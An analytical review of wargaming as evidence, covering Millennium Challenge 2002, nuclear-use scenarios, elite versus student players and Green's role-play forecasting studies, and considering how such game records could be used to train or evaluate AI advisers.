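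In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) explain the power of role-play by comparing players with readers of novels. A reader briefly believes the story and then sorts fact from fiction, but doesn't have to act on it. A player has to act in front of other people, in somebody else's role, and can keep up that role only by thinking as if the situation were real. Players also help to create the story through their decisions and have to answer for them. Perla and McGrady argue that this gives players a "synthetic experience", closer to having lived through a crisis than to having read about one. Their main example of success is the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s, which helped to train the commanders who later won the Pacific war.

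Perla and McGrady's psychological evidence is weaker. In one experiment, students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he had been the first president. Perla and McGrady admit that this doesn't prove much. The evidence that games hold people's attention is somewhat better, though paying attention to a scenario doesn't make it realistic. When Schneider and colleagues gave the same scenario to players online and to survey respondents, 97.5 per cent of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73 per cent of the respondents.

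Perla and McGrady warn that players can learn a false lesson from a gripping game. In June 2001, former officials played Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack on the United States. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which made the outbreak practically unstoppable. Perla and McGrady consider that rate far too high. The former senator Sam Nunn, who had played the president, told Congress of "simulated shock, stress, and horror" and said that the country was unprepared. The players' distress was real, but it resulted from the infection rate the designers had assumed.

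Synthetic experience also benefits the player. An officer who has panicked once in a game may keep calm in a real emergency, even if the two crises have little in common. An AI system doesn't gain this experience from a transcript of the game. The transcript's value for training depends on how good the recorded moves and reasons are.

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the Naval War College, compares a game with the calculations for a bridge. An engineer knows the materials and the formulas, so the answer deserves great confidence. In war, too many important factors are unknown, so a game can produce only what Rubel calls indicative knowledge. It can point to possible situations and possible causal links, which somebody then has to judge.

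He also describes "game artifacts", errors that come from the game and not from the problem it represents. One is excessive aggression, which he blames on the endgame effect and on the lack of real deaths and of subordinates who would protest. In Cold War games, players on the American side often lost groups of landing ships because they had left them exposed.

Rubel objects most strongly to counting how often something happens across different games. Suppose several ships of the same new type sink in each of two games. In the first, the umpires were testing the ship's defences, but in the second they sank the ships deliberately to see how headquarters would handle the reports. Adding up the losses would suggest that the ship is vulnerable, although those in the second game had nothing to do with its defences. Rubel would rather combine what each game reveals about a problem, such as a flaw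 in a plan or a shortage of a certain weapon.

SIGNAL's designers argued the opposite. In *Next-generation wargames*, Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues (2018) called for games that many people could play under controlled conditions, producing enough data for statistical analysis and experiments that others could repeat. In later lecture slides, Reddie (2024) listed the faults of traditional games. Their samples are biased, their umpires and sponsors can influence the results, and their data are often a by-product that the organisers keep to themselves. The Heritage Foundation (2026) ran one exercise about a war over Taiwan, with 15 players, and added AI simulations based on its findings. It concluded from these, among other things, that limited nuclear use would not automatically become an all-out exchange, but a game run once cannot show how likely such restraint is.

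Oberholtzer and colleagues replied to the 2018 article a year later, arguing that counting outcomes misses why players made their choices and that human adjudication matters. The International Crisis Wargame supports the first objection because its count of nuclear strikes leaves out the most alarming plans, those that automated a nuclear launch. It also supports the second, because the game has no umpire to decide whether an automatic launch system invented by a team deters Other State or goes off by mistake.

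Much of Rubel's criticism of counting does not apply to this game, because every team received the same scenarios and no umpire steered the results. Rubel accepts statistics from simple games that researchers run many times to study how headquarters communicate, since the communication in them is real. The teams in the crisis game also held real discussions, but about an imaginary danger. If all 115 teams were bolder than a real cabinet because nobody could die, running the game another thousand times would only measure their boldness more precisely. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, make the same point about repeated runs of one AI model, and they add that games bias human players towards action. They also report that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed had too few control runs and did not adequately test for statistical significance.

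The two sides have since moved closer together. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), co-written by a leading advocate of experimental games, says that a wargame's value lies partly in how and why players decide, and calls the debriefing essential. It still describes the debate over the "art" and "science" of wargames as interminable.

### Whether players must be real decision-makers

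According to PolicyEd, one requirement of a good analytic game is that its players resemble real decision-makers. If this is right, a developer should ignore most cheap game data, including nearly everything from students and online workers.

The broadest evidence against it comes from a 2022 review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer. He collected experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Each experiment changed some detail of a situation and measured how much people's answers shifted. The shift differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons, after a correction for the number of tests. Kertzer also found that elites and the public held similar views on foreign policy once he adjusted for differences such as age and education.

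Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the basic result but found a serious weakness, which is that many of the experiments had hardly moved anyone. If neither generals nor students react to a change in the scenario, their reactions match, but that is no evidence that generals think like students. In the 30 comparisons where the elites clearly reacted, their reaction differed from the public's in 19, or 63 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because picking the largest elite reactions also picks the ones that chance exaggerated. The true share is likely to lie between Kertzer's 12 per cent and 63 per cent, which is too wide a range to justify replacing officials with students in a nuclear game.

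*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines the records of 26 political-military games that the US government held between 1958 and 1972, with senior officials and officers among the players. It finds that players were strongly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019), a review of the study, reports that players mentioned the fear of retaliation in twelve games, the lack of any military need in nine, damage to their country's reputation in eight, and ethical reasons in only three. In one game, the officials saw no point in small nuclear weapons even though the designers had tried to make them as attractive and as safe to use as possible.

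The officials were also much more cautious than Stanford students who played similar games in the 1960s. This doesn't contradict Kertzer, who mainly compared how far people shift when a situation changes. Students and officials could react equally to a new weapon even if the students started out far more willing to use one. Records of ordinary players might therefore help show the effect of a change, but they are a poor guide to how often leaders would use nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the officials' caution came from their jobs or from being older than the students.

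Ludvik finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In one case, players said both that nuclear weapons had no real role in the conflict and that using them might cause escalation, and Pauly classified this as fear of retaliation alone. Interpreting the players' choices also depends on the scenario, but the available summary of one game gives little detail beyond a crisis in Poland. If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stood by, nobody would have expected nuclear use, and we can infer little about the players from its absence.

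Schneider and colleagues conclude from their game that the nuclear taboo, a moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons, remains strong. Ludvik draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Pauly's records, where players hardly ever mentioned morality. Yet players in both sets of games behaved in much the same way. People may leave their deepest reasons unsaid, especially among officers discussing military options, so the lack of moral language does not prove that morality played no part.

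### Why nuclear weapons go off in scenarios

In *Politically unthinkable?*, Michaels (2024) asks why nuclear use is common in scenarios when no government has ordered it since 1945. He answers that scenario writers usually want to know what happens after the first nuclear strike, so they assume the decision to launch instead of explaining it.

His main case is the surprise attack that American planners feared during the Cold War. In this scenario, the Soviet Union destroys American missiles in their silos, bombers on the ground and submarines in port, then threatens American cities unless the United States gives in. Critics attacked the technical details, noting for example that fewer than a fifth of the American warheads able to reach the Soviet Union were on land-based missiles. Hardly anyone asked what the Soviet leaders wanted. Writers who did mention a goal suggested something like getting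 the Americans out of Europe, without explaining how killing millions of Americans would achieve it. A 1983 study by Harvard experts described a scenario in which the Soviet Union killed 15 million Americans over the status of Berlin.

Michaels argues that such scenarios leave out most of what restrains real governments. Leaders worry about being the first to break the taboo, about world opinion and their own voters, and about international law. They can also fight on with conventional weapons or accept a partial defeat, as the United States eventually did in Vietnam. A believable scenario, in his view, has to do four things:

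- show why nuclear weapons would serve a political goal better than the alternatives
- explain what has become bad enough to overturn decades of restraint
- identify who gives the order, and when
- show that those leaders understand how much the world will change afterwards

Games can restore some of this, because players bring their own sense of politics. Thomas Schelling, who ran games about Berlin in 1961, found it very hard to keep a crisis going. Carl Kaysen, one of the players, recalled that whatever Schelling did, "we damped it down". Michaels writes that when nuclear weapons did go off in wargames, the designers had often stretched the scenario to suit their clients. A game can also remove politics on purpose. In a series of wargames by the Washington think tank CSIS (2024), players acted as military commanders who could recommend nuclear use, and the designers minimised political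 factors. The designers stated that they were not studying how likely nuclear use was, so the frequencies from these games are not forecasts.

The International Crisis Wargame does fairly well by Michaels's four standards. It has a cabinet with a head of state, and its second scenario is worse than almost any crisis since 1945. But it includes no allies, and it ends before players have to deal with the aftermath of any nuclear strike. It also gives no reason for Other State, whose invasion is under way, to start a nuclear war.

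The strategist Herman Kahn answered this kind of criticism long before Michaels wrote. He asked colleagues to write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, and the result seemed too implausible to take seriously. Michaels replies that analysts must still start from how governments have behaved and explain any departure from it.

That record is useful but short. Michaels lists thirteen wars and crises with a nuclear side, from the Berlin blockade to the war in Ukraine, and none ended in nuclear use. If each had carried the same independent risk *p*, the probability of no nuclear use would be (1 − *p*)^13. At 9 per cent, the rate in the second scenario, that probability is 29 per cent, so the game is consistent with the record. Any risk up to about 21 per cent is reasonably compatible with the record. Real crises differ a great deal, and few were as desperate as the second scenario,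 so this is only a rough check. It can rule out games with very high rates of nuclear use, but it can't show that a game with a lower rate is accurate.

### Which parts of the record each side would trust

A developer who wants feedback for an AI adviser could take the teams' choices, the frequencies of those choices or the reasons behind them.

Rubel would accept the choices as examples of what informed people might do, and as a source of problems that planners had overlooked. Experimenters would be more interested in how choices changed between conditions. Neither would assume that a popular choice was a good one. In the second scenario, more than four-fifths of the teams with an exploit attacked Other State's nuclear command network, which Schneider and colleagues consider one of the most dangerous behaviors they saw. A model trained to imitate those teams would learn to recommend the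 same attack.

The two sides disagree most about frequencies. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises people who want a numerical answer to use another method. Experimenters want numbers mainly to compare conditions, and the comparison between teams with and without an exploit is much stronger evidence than the 9 per cent. A developer could use that comparison to label which of two situations is more likely to lead to nuclear use by players like these. Applying the label to governments would require assuming that officials in a real crisis react to a cyber weapon as the players did, and Kertzer's review is too weak to support that assumption.

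Both sides value reasons, but reasons are the hardest part to turn into labels. Ludvik doubted a quarter of Pauly's classifications, which suggests that a judge model trained on one scholar's categories would also learn that scholar's disputable decisions. Schneider and colleagues' records are better in one respect, because the players never learned how the crisis ended, but the players may still have made their choices sound wiser in the survey than they had been in discussion.

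Usable records are also hard to get. ARI, a US technology policy group, reports that the Pentagon's classified games collect data in ways that prevent anyone from training models on them or comparing one game with another. Schneider and colleagues published their replication files, but 115 teams are far too few to train a model from scratch, though enough to test one. A developer could give an AI adviser the same two scenarios, tell it that hackers may have entered the command network, and see whether it proposes to automate the launch. The developer could then compare its answer with the human teams' plans to see how unusual it was, but not whether it was wise, because that would depend on what Other State did next, and the game stops before then.

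## Millennium Challenge 2002: when organisers restrict the players

Unlike the International Crisis Wargame, Millennium Challenge 2002 had a live enemy commander and a control group that ruled on each attack. Its organiser, US Joint Forces Command, also had a stake in the result, because it was using the exercise to test ideas about how to fight that it had spent years developing. When the enemy sank much of the American fleet at the start, Joint Forces Command put most of the ships back and then restricted what the enemy could do.

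U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the event the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted, with over 13,500 personnel at 25 locations. The experiment ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and cost about $250 million. Congress had ordered both live troops and simulation, so the organisers linked 42 computer models and ran them alongside real landings and parachute drops. The experiment's central idea, "rapid decisive operations", was to defeat a regional power quickly by combining force with diplomacy and information, and by studying the enemy's politics, economy and society in detail.

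The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. The American side was called Blue. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the forces of a rogue general who had seized some disputed islands. Before the exercise, General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, described it as free play and said Red had a chance of winning.

### Nineteen ships or four

Blue sent Red eight demands with a deadline on the morning of 27 July. Van Riper struck first because he had tried twice to open talks and now expected an attack, according to his report *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. Couriers carried his most sensitive messages, and control towers signalled to aircraft with lights, which left Blue little radio traffic to intercept. Jones writes in *How the U.S. military lost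 a $250 million war game in minutes* that Red destroyed nineteen ships, including the aircraft carrier, within ten minutes.

A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience assessed the damage ship by ship. The control group then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or a landing ship. Van Riper reports that the group had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue.

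Red's success was partly an artefact of the simulation. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a Pentagon briefing, Kernan explained that the live landing ships had to keep to fixed sea lanes. The software moved the simulated fleet to match, which put the ships just off the shore instead of over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the ships' automatic defences in the model because they were attacking civilian traffic. According to *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog's review of the command's replies, Major General Dean Cash said that the Blue commander knew Red was planning a strike, but that a modelling fault kept his naval staff from finding out.

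According to Van Riper's report, another fault prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. When the naval expert repeated his assessment without any hits from the air-launched missiles, only one more ship survived, the cruiser *Antietam*. But he did not correct for the fleet's position or its disabled defences, so his figure is not reliable either. Control could have asked him to correct for those too. Control's own figure of four was instead the number of ships the exercise could do without.

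### The case for restarting, and what came after

The live troops gave the organisers a strong reason to continue. Kernan had only 36 hours with the large transport aircraft and about 17 days for the whole operation, because the armed forces needed their equipment elsewhere after the attacks of September 2001. Thousands of soldiers had a landing to practise and couldn't wait while a simulation was stopped and restarted. The services and commands had also brought dozens of their own projects to test. General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that reviving a player killed on the first day would yield thirteen more days of experiment instead of leaving him idle. Micah Zenko, who has written a book on red teams, told Jones that refloating the ships was legitimate if the exercise required it.

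This argument works for some of the tests. Kernan was pleased with a system that let a commander aboard an aircraft plan a landing while in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders. Testing that system required a landing to plan, but not an enemy who could win. The exercise did need such an enemy to test whether rapid decisive operations would defeat one, and Van Riper writes that from 29 July Blue no longer faced an enemy who could win.

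The organisers had already declared 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. "non-experimental" because Blue lacked the staff to operate around the clock. From 29 July, however, Blue could start fights on land at night while Red could not. The staff shortage might justify a night-time ceasefire, but not one that bound only Red. On the same day, the exercise director began sending orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Control told Red's air-defence units to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes, and planned to turn the units off itself if that failed. Later, when Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, control scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue also could not find Red's commander in the simulation, so control supplied his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

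The reasons for banning Red's chemical weapons changed. On 29 July the exercise director said using them did not fit the Red commander's character. On 1 August control said Blue's response would require a higher level of secrecy than the exercise had. At the September briefing, Kernan said contaminating the landing area would have forced Blue to wait, and the exercise had the aircraft for only 36 hours, which left no time for that. His explanation is the most convincing of the three, but Van Riper's report says Red's players heard a different one.

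Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander and stayed on as an adviser. He had an interest in defending his own plan, but in his report he rated several of the restrictions as having only minor effects on the experiment. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result in advance, but said that much of the criticism was valid from Red's point of view. In its final report, the command later conceded that limits on Red had scripted the ending and ensured a Blue victory.

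### How an institution can distort a game

An organiser can favour a plan before play starts by choosing the scenario. Red had wanted to lay mines and fire on ships in the seventeen days before the exercise began, but Blue's forces reached the Gulf unhindered during that time. Blue also fired 67 more new missile interceptors than the Navy would have owned, even if the first fifty had arrived a year early. Van Riper warns against drawing conclusions from the success of Blue's missile defence. He accepts that peace talks could not succeed in an exercise of this kind. That restriction is reasonable when the aim is to practise a landing, but it means the record cannot show whether talking would have been wiser.

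Control changed what the players' moves achieved, openly when it overruled the adjudication on the ships and less visibly when it made no ruling at all. Red carried out nine successful terrorist attacks in Blue's area of operations, but most of the terrorist actions had no measurable effect on Blue because control did not adjudicate them. U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) recalls the Japanese wargame before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which umpires cancelled the sinking of several carriers to avoid offending their superiors. Japan then lost carriers in the real battle. Such stories overrepresent umpires' mistakes, because people don't retell the cases in which umpires rightly threw out a freak result.

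Even a fairly run game can mislead if the organiser selects which lessons to report. In War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge, who both worked on red teams for the exercise, write that the control group promised to mention the earlier runs in the analysis but did not. The developers of the new concepts oversaw the Red, Blue and control groups as well as the analysis. After smaller tests, independent analysts had recommended scrapping the concepts, and the command had replaced those analysts with its own staff. The deputy commander then declared the concepts validated. Kernan was more careful and told reporters that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward.

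Reports of success can also leave out the conditions behind it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, an Air Force commander reports that stealth aircraft got inside Red's air defences and opened the way for other forces. Someone who read only that article would not know that control had ordered some of Red's defences to switch on their radars, though it is unclear whether these were the defences the stealth aircraft got past.

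The command was also under pressure to produce results. In 2002, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that no recommendation from joint experiments had yet been approved or put into practice.

### Malign games and safeguards

In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, a group of experienced wargamers examined how someone could deliberately rig a game (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017). They call a game malign if it looks valid and leads a decision-maker into bad decisions. They write that the cause is careerism or corruption at worst, but can also be people who sincerely believe they are right and want to keep out contradictory results. They borrow three risk factors from research on scientific fraud: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, their careers were under pressure, and nobody expected their experiments to be exactly reproducible. All three are common in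 wargaming, though the group stresses that they do not prove anyone cheated.

The group lists 29 safeguards. An independent board would review the scenario and assumptions before play and could reject them. Outside monitors would sit with each team, and an external archive would hold the data with a log of every change. The sponsor could play Red, but not Blue or the umpire. A sponsor playing Red has a reason to look for the plan's weaknesses, but a sponsor who wants the plan to succeed could still play Red badly. The group expects objections to the cost and replies that it should depend on how much a decision matters.

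Downes-Martin and colleagues include the sponsor's acceptance in their working definition of a valid game, and one member of the group writes that a game should count as valid if the sponsor leaves satisfied. A game that flatters the sponsor would meet that standard. Review by the board is a better test, provided the sponsor does not choose the board's members.

### What a model would learn from the log

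Suppose a defence ministry favours a quick landing over a blockade and plays each plan ten times. The umpires rule that the landing wins four of its games and the blockade wins six. The organisers then overturn three of the landing's defeats so that training can continue, and the log records only the final results.

| | Umpires' rulings | Organisers' log |
|---|---|---|
| Landing: wins in 10 games | 4 | 7 |
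| Blockade: wins in 10 games | 6 | 6 |
| Brier score of a model that gives the landing a 40% chance | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Brier score of a model that gives the landing a 70% chance | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Changing three results out of twenty reverses the ranking of the plans. A model rewarded for wins in the log will recommend the landing, which is what the organisers wanted. Testing the model on the same log won't reveal the mistake, because the wrong forecast gets a better (lower) Brier score on that log.

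More games would not help if the organisers kept intervening at the same rate. When a plan truly wins a share *p* of its games and the organisers overturn a share *q* of its defeats, the log shows

recorded win rate = *p* + *q*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.4 and *q* at 0.5, the result is 0.7 however many games the ministry plays. The landing scores higher than the blockade once the organisers overturn more than a third of the landing's defeats.

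Some reversals are fair. If one of the three defeats resulted from a software fault, as the loss of the *Antietam* did, the landing should have five wins, which still puts it second. But organisers tend to look for faults after a defeat they dislike, while faults that favoured their plan remain in the data, so someone has to check the victories too.

A reward for the final result would also credit the wrong moves. Blue announced a deadline, kept its fleet near the shore, lost much of it and won after the restart. A model trained on that victory could learn that the deadline and the fleet's position were part of a winning strategy. A developer should treat the restart as a new game, so that the original ends with Blue's defeat and the new one begins with a restored fleet and an enemy who may not fight freely. Moves from the new game could still teach a model how staff organise a landing, but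 they are weak evidence of how a free enemy would respond.

### What an auditor would need

An AI company could easily end up in Joint Forces Command's position. It might build a simulated crisis, write the scoring rules, test its own adviser and advertise the score. It would also have good reasons to intervene, such as when a run crashes or an opponent exploits a loophole. If the umpire is a language model, rewording its instructions could change the results without anyone overruling a decision. A ministry that trains an adviser on games based on its own plans has the same conflict of interest.

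An auditor would need the raw moves, including who ordered each one and which requests control refused. A log of only completed actions would omit Red's two attempts to use chemical weapons and might make the order to switch on the radars look like Red's own choice. The auditor would also need every version of a ruling, from the software's original result to the final decision, along with the version of the software and rules that produced it. For the lost ships, the archive should include both the expert's assessment and control's. It should also include abandoned runs and earlier drafts of the scenario.

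Each change needs a written reason, signed by whoever ordered it, before play resumes. A 2016 War on the Rocks article similarly urged designers to explain changes made during a game to both analysts and players. An outside body should hold the archive, and secret games need an auditor with security clearance. Jones requested Van Riper's report in 2013 and received a partly censored copy eleven years later.

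With these records, the auditor could restore the overturned results, recalculate the score and ask outsiders to re-examine a random sample of rulings, including victories. The auditor would also have to judge the written reasons for the reversals, because a count alone cannot distinguish bias from chance. The landing suffered six of the ten defeats in the ministry's twenty games. If the organisers had picked three defeats at random to overturn, there would have been a one-in-six chance that all three were the landing's.

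## Role-playing real conflicts and comparing the result with what happened

Nobody could check Blue's victory in Millennium Challenge against a real landing, because none took place. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, avoided this problem with a method he calls simulated interaction, in which people role-play real conflicts, nearly all of them already settled. Students played the parties in disguised versions of strikes, a takeover and a dispute over a river, and Green compared their decisions with those the real parties made. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) found that 62 per cent of the forecasts from these sessions were correct across eight conflicts. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, read the same descriptions and were right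 31 per cent of the time.

### One conflict from briefing to score

In 1961 the appliance maker Philco offered a supermarket chain an unusual deal. Philco would sell large appliances through the chain, and customers paying in instalments would get a monthly discount worth 5 per cent of their grocery receipts, with Philco and the chain splitting the cost. Philco wanted to know whether the chain would accept.

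J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton business school had already turned this case into a role-play, and Green used his results. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) describes the sessions, in which two people played Philco's side and two played the supermarket chain's. They read a description that hid the companies' identities but kept the important facts. After 20 minutes of preparation, the two pairs met at a conference table, which Armstrong told them was at the chain's headquarters. They negotiated until they agreed or ran out of time. Each player then wrote down the decision or, if there was none, what they thought further talks would have produced.

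The answer sheet had three main options: accept the plan, accept a limited version or reject it. The real chain accepted the plan, and nine of the 12 role-play forecasts (75 per cent) were right. One of the 37 forecasts by people who had only read and discussed the case was right. Green later sent the case to game theorists, and seven of the 13 who answered expected a short trial. Their answer sheet also had an option that covered both the right answer and one other. Green first counted this option as correct and later gave it half a point, which cut the game theorists' score from 31 to 23 per cent.

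Green used larger groups in the conflicts he staged himself. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes one of them, a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, with two players on each side and a fifth as mediator. The players wore name badges, arranged their own meetings and could improvise as long as they stayed in character. If they had no deal after 30 minutes, they had to bring in the mediator, to imitate a new employment law. Eighteen of the 22 groups chose the real outcome. Two of those groups were made up of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. They talked for an hour and a half without agreeing, but both named the right outcome when Green asked how the talks would have ended.

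### Accuracy across the eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong (2004) also tested a cheaper method in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. They asked experts to list similar past conflicts and rate how similar each one was, then used the outcome of the closest match as the forecast. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for each method.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
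|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupying a Dutch museum | 17 | 5 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| Philco and the supermarket | 33 | 15 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| British Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Iraq, Syria and the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
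| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 46 | 62 |

One of the eight conflicts had six options, three had four and four had three, so a person choosing at random would be right (1/6 + 3 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/3) / 8 = 28 per cent of the time.

The averages give each conflict equal weight. They summarise 105 forecasts from simulated interaction, 101 by 23 game theorists, 354 by students using their own judgement and 97 from analogies. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, an earlier working paper (Green, 2004), reported 102 forecasts by game theorists and 357 by students, with an average of 32 per cent for the students.

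Combining the role-play sessions improved accuracy. The most common role-play decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer. The role-players missed the museum protest, where the Dutch government gave in to the artists, but 13 of their 14 forecasts for that conflict were right or close.

These results surprised people. Green and Armstrong had asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate they expected each method to be. They typically guessed 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for students playing roles. Experts on conflict who used no particular method were right only 32 per cent of the time, so inexperience alone does not explain the students' poor unaided forecasts.

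### Why acting out a conflict may help

A person forecasting alone has to imagine the first offer, the other side's reply and the response to that reply. A mistake at any step affects everything after it. In a role-play, another person replies for the other side and may refuse an offer that the forecaster was sure they would accept.

To test whether knowing the roles would be enough, Armstrong gave role descriptions to 48 pairs of people and had them discuss the Philco and museum cases from the parties' point of view. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had not seen the roles. *Role Thinking*, a later study of nine conflicts, asked people to imagine themselves in the parties' positions without acting anything out. Naval postgraduate students were right 31 per cent of the time and undergraduates 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Groups who acted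 out the conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

Game theorists did better than role-players in one case. In 1969 the drug company Upjohn had to decide what to do about Panalba, a drug that US regulators wanted to take off the market. Role-players formed Upjohn's board, and nobody played the regulators. The boards matched Upjohn's real decision 76 per cent of the time, while game theorists predicted it 84 per cent of the time. One case proves little, but this result is what we would expect if role-players' advantage in other cases comes from having an opponent.

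Wright, a forecasting researcher, suggested another explanation, summarised in the blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). Everyone has been in disputes, but someone reading about a corporate takeover may not see what it has in common with a family argument until she is in the middle of it. If Wright is correct, older players with more experience should make better forecasts. Green's groups are too small to test this.

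The advantage may also shrink as the number of parties grows. Starting in 1908, students at Washington and Lee University held mock conventions to predict whom an American political party would nominate for president. Between 1936 and 1984 they were right eight times out of 12, as often as opinion polls taken at about the same time.

### The objections and how well they hold up

Simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the methods were equally good, this would happen by chance only once in 256 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But eight conflicts is a small sample, and they may not resemble others.

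Armstrong warned that researchers may pick past conflicts because they ended surprisingly, which puts forecasters at a disadvantage. Green checked for this by comparing the four conflicts game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. Simulated interaction reduced errors by 49 per cent in the first group and 45 per cent in the second. However, this check covers only conflicts that somebody had already chosen.

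The advantage of simulated interaction over students' own judgement varied with the source of the cases. In the three that Armstrong had used first (the museum, the football players and Philco), students using their own judgement were right 11 per cent of the time on average, well below the 25 per cent they would have got by guessing. People do that badly only when the real outcome is unexpected. In the five cases Green wrote himself, the students averaged 43 per cent, against 66 per cent for simulated interaction. The advantage was therefore 23 percentage points in Green's cases, down from 44 in Armstrong's but still large. Armstrong's football sessions also produced one genuine prediction, because he published his forecast of a strike in a newspaper before the players walked out.

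The multiple-choice answers make the task easier than real forecasting. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers compiled the options after the conflict was over, when they could know which outcomes mattered. A manager facing a new dispute might leave the eventual outcome off the list. The right option was also sometimes unclear. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast. In three conflicts, most of them thought no option fully matched what had happened. Simulated interaction scored 6.6 out of 10 on their ratings, game theorists 4.3 and guessing 4.1, so the ranking does not depend on marking each forecast simply right or wrong.

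The forecasts are also not all independent. Armstrong's four cases, including Panalba, produced 119 role-play forecasts from 653 players. If all 83 Panalba boards had seven members, they account for 581 of those players, which leaves 72 for the other 36 forecasts. With four people per meeting, those 72 held only 18 meetings, so Armstrong apparently counted each side's answer as a separate forecast. He acknowledges that two such answers would be highly correlated. If so, the 105 forecasts came from about 87 meetings, and Philco's 12 from about six. The game theorists made more than four forecasts each, so their errors are not independent either.

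Several commentators thought the comparison was unfair to game theory. Goodwin, and separately Erev and colleagues, suggested that game theory might suit some types of conflict better than others. In response, Green looked up the types of conflict that game theorists had tried to forecast, then added the takeover, the pay-grade dispute and the Euphrates conflict. The game theorists did better on these, averaging 39 per cent, but simulated interaction averaged 63 per cent.

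A harder problem is that the game theorists may not have used much game theory. Green emailed 558 addresses and got usable answers from 21 people, who spent about 40 minutes on each case. He then asked five economics students to rate how far the experts' explanations applied game theory, and the average was 2.2 out of 10. Six people who declined to take part had told him that the theory was not meant for such predictions. Green accepts that he tested game theorists and not formal models. His results are therefore a good reason not to rely on a game theorist's quick opinion, but they are little evidence of what a carefully built model could do.

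Green also dropped Panalba, the one case where game theorists had beaten role-players, from the later comparison. His reason, that the opposing sides never met, was sound, but he adopted it after seeing the results. Including Panalba raises the game theorists' average to 37 per cent and simulated interaction's to 63 per cent, so dropping it made little difference.

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argues that the study favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered, had no time limit and knew that Green would publish their names, whereas many of the role-players were students in a class. Armstrong was not neutral, because he had pioneered the role-playing method and had promised Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green dealt reasonably with reviewers' concerns. He did call for a replication by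 somebody who believed in game theory, as did Green (2002) in *Embroiled in a conflict*, his reply to the critics.

In 2005 Green still knew of no comparable research except his own and Armstrong's. The 60 per cent in *Role Thinking* is probably not an independent replication either, because averaging the eight cases in the table with one earlier case of Armstrong's, a negotiation over a journal's royalties, gives the same figure.

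### Language models in the roles

Nobody appears to have rerun Green's conflicts with language models as the players. Doing so would cost little, but the results would be hard to interpret. Green could exclude anyone who recognised a case, whereas a model's training data may include accounts of the conflict, or even Green's own papers. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to pretend not to know an outcome does not reliably stop that outcome from influencing its behaviour. The same doubt applies to WarAgent, which used language models to simulate the two world wars and is described in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). A fair test would need conflicts that ended after the model's training cutoff.

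Two recent projects use parts of Green's design. *SoCRATES* (2026) builds negotiations from real conflicts and gives the parties fictional names, but it scores an AI mediator on how far the parties agree, not on whether they reach the same outcome as the real parties. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares language models with groups of students in geopolitical simulations. It prompts a single model to choose actions for all five governments, three per government in each of two rounds. This is closer to one forecaster imagining every side than to simulated interaction, and people who forecast that way did little better than guessing.

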